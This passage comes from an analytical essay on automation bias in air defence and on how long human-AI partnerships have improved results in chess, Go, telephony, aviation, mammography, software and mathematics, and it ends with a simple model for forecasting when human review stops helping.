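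In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. The planes were partly hidden, and people had seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

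People changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Changing an answer was often right, so these rates measure how willing people were to follow advice, not how well they caught errors.

Later work gave reason to doubt that the public can stand in for military personnel. Horowitz and Kahn had thought it could, because anyone can compare wing shapes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. Their statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong on the easier trials.

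The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group was as accurate in the test as in practice, subtracting those who switched to the AI's wrong answer gives a rough *c* of 69% for cadets and 34% for the public. Most of that gap comes from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft, and less than a third from their greater resistance to bad advice.

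Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45% of trials. This is probably a large overestimate of *v*, though a true value that high would be alarming. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

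*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) found that random advice from a robot cut people's accuracy by about 20% in two experiments. People were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to stop them from killing than lead them to kill. Given bad advice, an air defence crew with the same tendency might let attackers through more often than it shot down friendly aircraft, although Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

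The design of a display matters too. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects. Some wore a display that pointed an arrow at the supposed target, and for half the participants the cues were wrong on 17% of trials. When cues were wrong, people followed the most helpful kinds more blindly than the others. Warden and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study in which soldiers used a cue that was 85% reliable. Cues on a head-mounted display also made those soldiers worse at spotting dangerous targets that the system had not marked.

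Even so, people can do better by using automation than by ignoring it. In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, tested 17 military aviators on simulated flying tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators did better when they used it more. A 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found that automatic cues did not improve operators' detection while they were alert, but that with the cues it did not get worse as they tired.

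A service could measure *c* for its own crews. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate errors in an AI's output and recording whether operators report them, and it works through a hypothetical military example. In air defence, these drills would belong in a simulator, because a false track on a live display could lead to a real shot. The trainers should also include many attackers that the AI identifies correctly, or crews might learn to catch more errors by rejecting everything.

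### Can people make a fast system worse?

Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, think they can. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* compares future commanders to two women in a television comedy who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. The women fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees none left over and orders the belt to go faster.

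*Beyond Intuition*, in the college's online journal *War Room*, dates the essay's series to September 2024, a few months before the *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded operators to approve decisions in batches, accept the computer's recommendations without checking them, or change its settings without permission. The computer would then in effect be making the decisions while everyone still believed a person was in control.

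The delay from human review can be harmless in a small raid but let most of a large one through. Suppose a missile appears every five seconds, the operator takes eight seconds to review each one, and the defenders must launch within 24 seconds of its appearance. Each missile waits three seconds longer than the one before. The operator approves a launch against the sixth after 5 × 3 + 8 = 23 seconds, just in time. The seventh needs 26 seconds, so it gets through, as does every later one until the operator skips some of the backlog.

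The essay contains no data from air defence. One of its main examples is Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza. One user reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

Air defence has better examples of what Hill and Gerras fear. An operator on the *Stark* silenced the missile alarm because it sounded too often, and the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's classification. But Echo Battery's commanders were also improvising when they ignored their screen, and they may have saved several friendly aircraft. In the 1958 Cornfield trial, the system did well with or without human intervention, which is further evidence against a general rule.

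A note to a War Room (2024) podcast with the two professors puts their case more bluntly: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." That fairly describes a supersonic missile attack on a ship, where *d* approaches one, but it would have been bad advice for Patriot crews in 2003, when even a small error rate could have made most missile warnings false.

Approving shots in batches can be a deliberate use of control, as when an Aegis crew writes a rule for automatic fire. The danger is much greater when people hand over a batch of decisions without knowing it, as the tactical director apparently did by ordering the launchers to ready.

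## How long human-machine pairs lasted in other fields, and what air defence adds

Chess offers the best evidence about when a person stops improving a machine's results, though even there the date is disputed. Chess players get a result after every game, and for years people using computers played in the same tournaments as computers alone. Air defence crews, by contrast, seldom fight, and afterwards they often can't tell whether their own judgement helped.

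Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish two gains that are easy to confuse. Let *P*(H) be the result a person achieves alone, *P*(A) the machine's result alone and *P*(H + A) the result of the pair. Then

augmentation = *P*(H + A) − *P*(H)

synergy = *P*(H + A) − max{*P*(H), *P*(A)}.

Only a pair with positive synergy is a centaur in the strict sense. Suppose a doctor finds 70 of 100 tumours alone, a program finds 90, and the doctor using the program finds 85. Augmentation, the gain over the doctor alone, is 15, but synergy, the gain over the better of the two, is −5. A hospital that never tested the program alone would see the improvement without knowing that the program does better by itself.

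### Chess and Go

The first complete chess program dates from 1957 and played like a beginner, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played the first match in which both players used a computer. According to AI Impacts, the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, although the two ratings come from separate pools of opponents.

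Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed entrants any help they liked. American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used a later program to compare 850 performances from these events with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the later program's choices, 85 came from the freestyle entrants, compared with about 50 expected if the two groups had been equally good. But the freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the computers when Regan ranked the performances by the average size of their errors, so the answer to whether people helped depends on the measure used.

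In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used freestyle chess as a model for future work, listed what the person contributed to a human-computer chess team. People could steer a program away from poor lines, decide when it should search for longer, and prepare traps in the opening. They could also run several programs, notice where the results differed, and have the programs search those positions more deeply. Cowen expected this last skill to stay useful longest.

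All of this takes time, so whether people helped in chess depended on how long the players had. In games of a minute or less, people had not helped for years. At 90 minutes a game they still helped around 2008 but perhaps no longer by 2013, and at a day per move they still did. In 2017 a computer playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best team with a person in it came third.

Correspondence chess players may use any program and can spend days on a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning a game by finding a move that led to a winning endgame. Programs of the time rated another move higher, which won a pawn but led to a certain draw. Edwards could out-research opponents in this way until programs began to evaluate positions with neural networks.

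Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes one win to an opponent's clerical error and the other to a player who abandoned nearly every game. The other 120 games produced a single ordinary win. If that win was entirely due to human skill, the more skilful side scored an average of 50.4% instead of 50%, a difference of about three rating points. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all of them draws. Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, because decisive games can take longer.

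If good play always leads to a draw, a person can add very little. Draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing, though, because nobody enters a program on its own for comparison.

Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), thought the chess centaur, a human paired with a chess engine, had lasted "barely a decade". Marmorstein (2026) says in *Software's Centaur Era* that it lasted for decades. Most of the disagreement disappears once the time limit is specified. At 90 minutes a game, the centaur lasted from 1998 until somewhere between 2008 and 2014, or 10 to 16 years. At days per move, it lasted until about 2022, or nearly 25 years.

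Gwern estimated that human-machine pairs lasted a year at most in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 but lost one game after misjudging its position, a mistake that a strong partner might have caught. By May 2017 a newer version had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. Nobody held a long series of freestyle tournaments to test this estimate. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had beaten a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another computer had found. A person watching for that trick could have improved the program's results years after 2017. Human help may therefore remain useful for much longer against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses, as an enemy air force would be.

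### Work where people stayed after the machine arrived

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first commercially used automatic telephone switch in the late 1880s, according to the Richmond Fed. AT&T, the largest American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last switchboard operators only in 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024). Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that AT&T mechanised over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. The rest took almost 40 more years. Their *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024) traces the delay to the operators' central place in the business. Nearly everything else the company did depended on how it connected calls, so it had to change much more than the switch.

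Sources disagree about when lifts could first run without an operator. The Health Care Blog quotes an engineer who dates push buttons to 1892, automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator to 1950. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* dates the automatic lift to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. The number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a news report of the time on Realtime1960s. Some women refused to board an empty car, because the operator had made them feel safer as well as stopping the lift level with the floor.

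The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator. This is weaker evidence for lasting human-machine partnerships than it seems, because an occupation can keep its name after a machine takes over its main task.

Airline pilots have stayed even longer. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. In the 1980s manufacturers designed new airliners without a place for the flight engineer, the third crew member, but kept both pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that it could not yet show that one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as two.

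In air traffic control, the computer's instructions now take priority over the controller's in the last seconds before a possible collision. The United States required large airliners to carry a collision-avoidance computer by the end of 1993. When two aircraft get too close, their computers assign one to climb and the other to descend. In July 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to descend while its computer instructed it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the airliner hit a cargo jet, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the computer if the two conflict. Controllers still keep aircraft apart over longer periods, so the division of work depends on the time available, as it does in air defence.

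Some metros have removed the train operator and others have not, though the task is much the same. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, and every train still has an operator in the cab. In 1983 Lille opened a metro with no staff on its trains. Lille built its stations with doors along the platform edge, whereas on the Victoria line the operator still watches the platform and deals with emergencies.

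Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The study did not test whether a safety driver would have reduced the number further, so it does not show that the machine alone was safer than the machine and a person together.

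### Mammography, software and mathematics

American regulators approved the first computer aid for reading mammograms in 1998, but later studies of its use found little or no benefit. Modern AI does better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared radiologists using AI with the usual two radiologists in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

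Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings by radiologists, or about 1.1 per woman instead of two, so the AI had replaced much of the second reader's work. The trial shows that AI and a radiologist can beat two radiologists. It had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI. In 2013 Cowen imagined someone who helps a program read scans for thirteen years, needing more and more time to improve on it, until one day the help is worth nothing. Thirteen years have now passed, and even the best trial did not test whether the radiologist's help has reached that point.

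In software, GitHub released a preview of its Copilot coding assistant in June 2021. *The centaur programmer* (2023) predicted from the freestyle tournaments that programmers with AI would be more effective than AI alone. By January 2026 some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced, according to an interview with its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*).

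The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much people still contribute. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI removes nine-tenths of that, the remaining work takes 64% of the original time (60% + 4%), so the engineer gets about 1.6 times as much done. The engineer then spends nearly all their time deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. How long people keep improving the result will depend on those tasks, and AI is taking over more of them too.

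Automation in mathematics has moved very quickly. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but it worked on a narrow kind of problem. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Computers can also verify proofs written in a formal language. Explaining a proof to other people may remain a human task for longer, but it improves their understanding of the proof rather than the search for it.

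The table lists the dates alongside the two parts of air defence that differ most. "Not measured" means that no good comparison has shown whether the pair or the machine alone performs better.

| Field | A machine first did the core task usefully | People stopped improving the result | People removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 90 minutes a game | Late 1990s | 2008 to 2014 (disputed) | No, people play for its own sake |
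| Chess, days per move | Late 1990s | About 2022 (disputed) | No, for the same reason |
| Go | 2016 | 2017 (disputed) | No, for the same reason |
| Telephone switching at AT&T | Late 1880s | Not measured | 1919 to 1978 |
| Lifts | 1900 or 1950 (disputed) | Not measured | Mostly between 1950 and 1963 in New York |
| Airliner cockpits | 1965, for landing | Not measured | Flight engineers from the 1980s, pilots not yet |
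| Air traffic control | 1993, for avoiding collisions | By 2002 in the last seconds (inferred from one accident and the rule change) | No |
| Metro trains | 1968 | Not measured | 1983 in Lille, not yet on the Victoria line |
| Cars, in Waymo's areas | 2020 | Not measured | 2020 |
| Mammography | 1998 or about 2020 (disputed) | Not measured | Much of the second reader's work, in trials |
| Software | 2021 | Not measured | No |
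| Mathematics | 1996 or 2026 (disputed) | 2026 for the main ideas of some proofs (disputed) | No |
| Air defence against sea-skimming missiles | 1980 | Not measured, probably early for individual shots | No, but on the loop in automatic mode |
| Air defence against aircraft | 1974, in trials | Not measured | No |

The third column is mostly empty because organisations rarely test a machine without its operator once the two are working together. AI developers, by contrast, usually test AI without people, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson complain in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. The paper calls for more tests in which people and AI solve tasks together.

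### What the experiments found in 2024 and since

Three MIT researchers, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, collected experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

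The average hid a difference between tasks. If people were better than the AI at a task, the pair tended to beat both, but if the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between fixed options, which is what an operator does when approving or vetoing a shot.

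Those experiments mostly used systems much weaker than today's, so the average describes older AI. The pattern in the results suggests that synergy should become rarer as AI improves, and a test of GPT-4 published the same month is consistent with that. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about two points out of 100 higher than doctors without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it often didn't use the better answer available to them.

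*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) gives more reason for hope. Shoresh paired a chess program that imitates human players with a much stronger one and found that the pair could, in principle, gain a lot by using the weaker program's move at the right moments. However, a network trained without chess expertise recognised those moments better than an expert did. Even where human-like play still helps, a machine may be better at deciding when to use it.

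Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the person's useful contribution shifts to other tasks rather than vanishing. In computer-assisted chess, skill at choosing and tuning programs came to matter more than skill at chess. A person who overrules a far stronger machine is more likely to spoil its choice than improve it, but may still help by setting goals or handling exceptions. An Aegis crew's role shifts in the same way when it stops approving shots and writes rules for automatic fire.

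### How fast people expect the change

Licklider allowed for anything between 10 and 500 years, and current forecasts are almost as far apart. Amodei gave a short one in February 2026. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, he said that software engineering was in its centaur phase, which might be "very brief", perhaps a few years. Small reports that a month earlier he had said models might do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' current work within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027. Amodei sells these models, which is a reason for caution, but he also sees unreleased ones before outsiders do.

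Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 would clearly prove wrong. It still expected AI by then to complete most research engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argued in 2023 that each field will go through its own transition to AI. In their scheme, people are at first better than AI, then teams of people and AI are better than either alone, and finally AI alone does about as well as the teams. The period when teams are best could be long in one field, brief in another and missing in a third. The order in which fields change also matters. For example, if AI takes over AI research before it takes over the work of coordinating people, the technology could advance faster than governments can respond.

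Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI adoption to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* draws a similar lesson from AT&T's switchboards.

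These forecasts contradict each other less than they appear to. Amodei and Gwern are mainly discussing when people stop improving the result, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly discussing when organisations change how they work. In software, the first could happen in 2027 and the second in 2045. Marmorstein connects the two by arguing that software jobs will last as long as people have anything left to contribute. This assumes that employers will notice when people stop contributing, but AT&T's history suggests that jobs can also continue after that point.

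### What air defence can and cannot predict

Phalanx has been able to fire by itself since 1980, and sailors still supervise it. The gap between a working machine and the removal of its operator can therefore exceed 40 years, even in organisations with plenty of money and a strong reason to want speed. Telephone switching and the Victoria line show that this isn't peculiar to weapons. Air defence thus partly supports the view that human-machine pairs in other fields should last for decades too.

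But air defence comes up in this argument because its operators stayed, so it is a biased sample. Suppose human-machine pairs last for decades in either 60% or 10% of fields. Someone who picks one field at random is six times as likely to find a lasting pair if the figure is 60%. Someone who looks through ten fields and reports one with a lasting pair is almost certain to find at least one if the figure is 60%, but still has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if it is 10%. The report is then only about 1.5 times as likely at the higher figure, so it is weak evidence for that figure.

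The machines also improved at very different rates. The top chess program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, according to AI Impacts. By the standard rating formula, the 2006 program would score about 2% against the 2020 one. Patriot's computer followed rules that programmers wrote, and Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests 14 years after the shootdowns of 2003. A system that learns from data can improve much faster if the data exist.

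Feedback has been scarce in air defence. Patriot units fought eleven engagements in the 2003 war, while a programmer can run thousands of automatic tests in an afternoon. Mistakes in air defence are also unusually serious. Programmers can correct most faulty software before it harms anyone, so their employers have less reason to keep a reviewer as a precaution.

Ballistic missile defence is the most direct counterexample, because it belongs to the same field. Patriot was introduced in 1984, and by 1991 its crews no longer approved individual shots at ballistic missiles. The crews stayed at their consoles, so counting them would not have revealed the change.

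This difference makes air defence more useful than a single case of long survival. The same services, and sometimes the same crews with the same equipment, quickly gave up individual decisions for one kind of target but kept them for another, mainly because the targets differed in how ambiguous they were and how much time they allowed. Kulveit and Hadshar's unit of a "field" is therefore too large, and forecasts should be about tasks, such as recognising an aircraft or finding the idea for a proof.

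### Features that make the period long or short

A simple model shows why forecasts differ so much. Suppose that a machine starts with an error rate *e*₀, which halves every *h* years, and that below some rate *e*\* a human reviewer does more harm than good, as in the earlier model of when review pays. People then go on improving the result for

*h* × log₂(*e*₀/*e*\*) years.

If the error rate starts at 30% and the reviewer stops helping at 1%, the rate has to halve about five times. That takes around 25 years if each halving takes five years, and two and a half years if each takes six months. The speed of improvement matters much more than the starting point, because doubling the initial error rate adds only one halving.

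The formula fails if the error rate stops falling, which may happen when a radar track doesn't show whose aircraft it is. A person with another source of information can then keep helping until someone connects that source to the computer.

| Feature of the task | Effect on how long people improve the result | Effect on how long organisations keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, cheap and reliable feedback | Shorter | Shorter |
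| Only seconds to decide | Shorter | Little, since a veto may remain |
| People have information the machine lacks | Longer, until someone connects it | Longer |
| An opponent looks for weaknesses | Longer, if people notice the trick | Longer |
| Mistakes kill or can't be undone | Longer, if people catch them | Longer |
| Much other work depends on the role | Little | Longer |
| Law or public trust requires a person | Little | Longer |
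| People do the task for its own sake | Little | Indefinite |

The first two features explain much of the contrast between chess and air defence. Chess programs learn from millions of games with known results, and people stopped being useful first in games with short time limits. In air defence, feedback is rare and opponents adapt, which should help human-machine pairs last longer, but against the fastest missiles the lack of time outweighs both factors.

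Based on these features, finding proofs should have one of the shortest periods of human-machine pairing of any skilled work. A proof checker gives an immediate answer, a failed attempt harms nobody, and no opponent interferes. The period should be nearly as short for writing code to a clear specification. It should be longer for deciding what the software ought to do, because the customer may not know until the product exists, and much of the relevant information isn't written down. It should also be longer for security work, which involves an opponent.

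Mammography should fall in between. A missed cancer may take two years to appear, which slows feedback, but screening programmes keep millions of old scans with known outcomes, so developers don't have to wait for new ones. Liability and patients' trust could keep a radiologist in the process even after one no longer improves the results. A trial with a third group, in which the AI reads alone and doctors examine only the women it recalls, would show whether radiologists still improve them.
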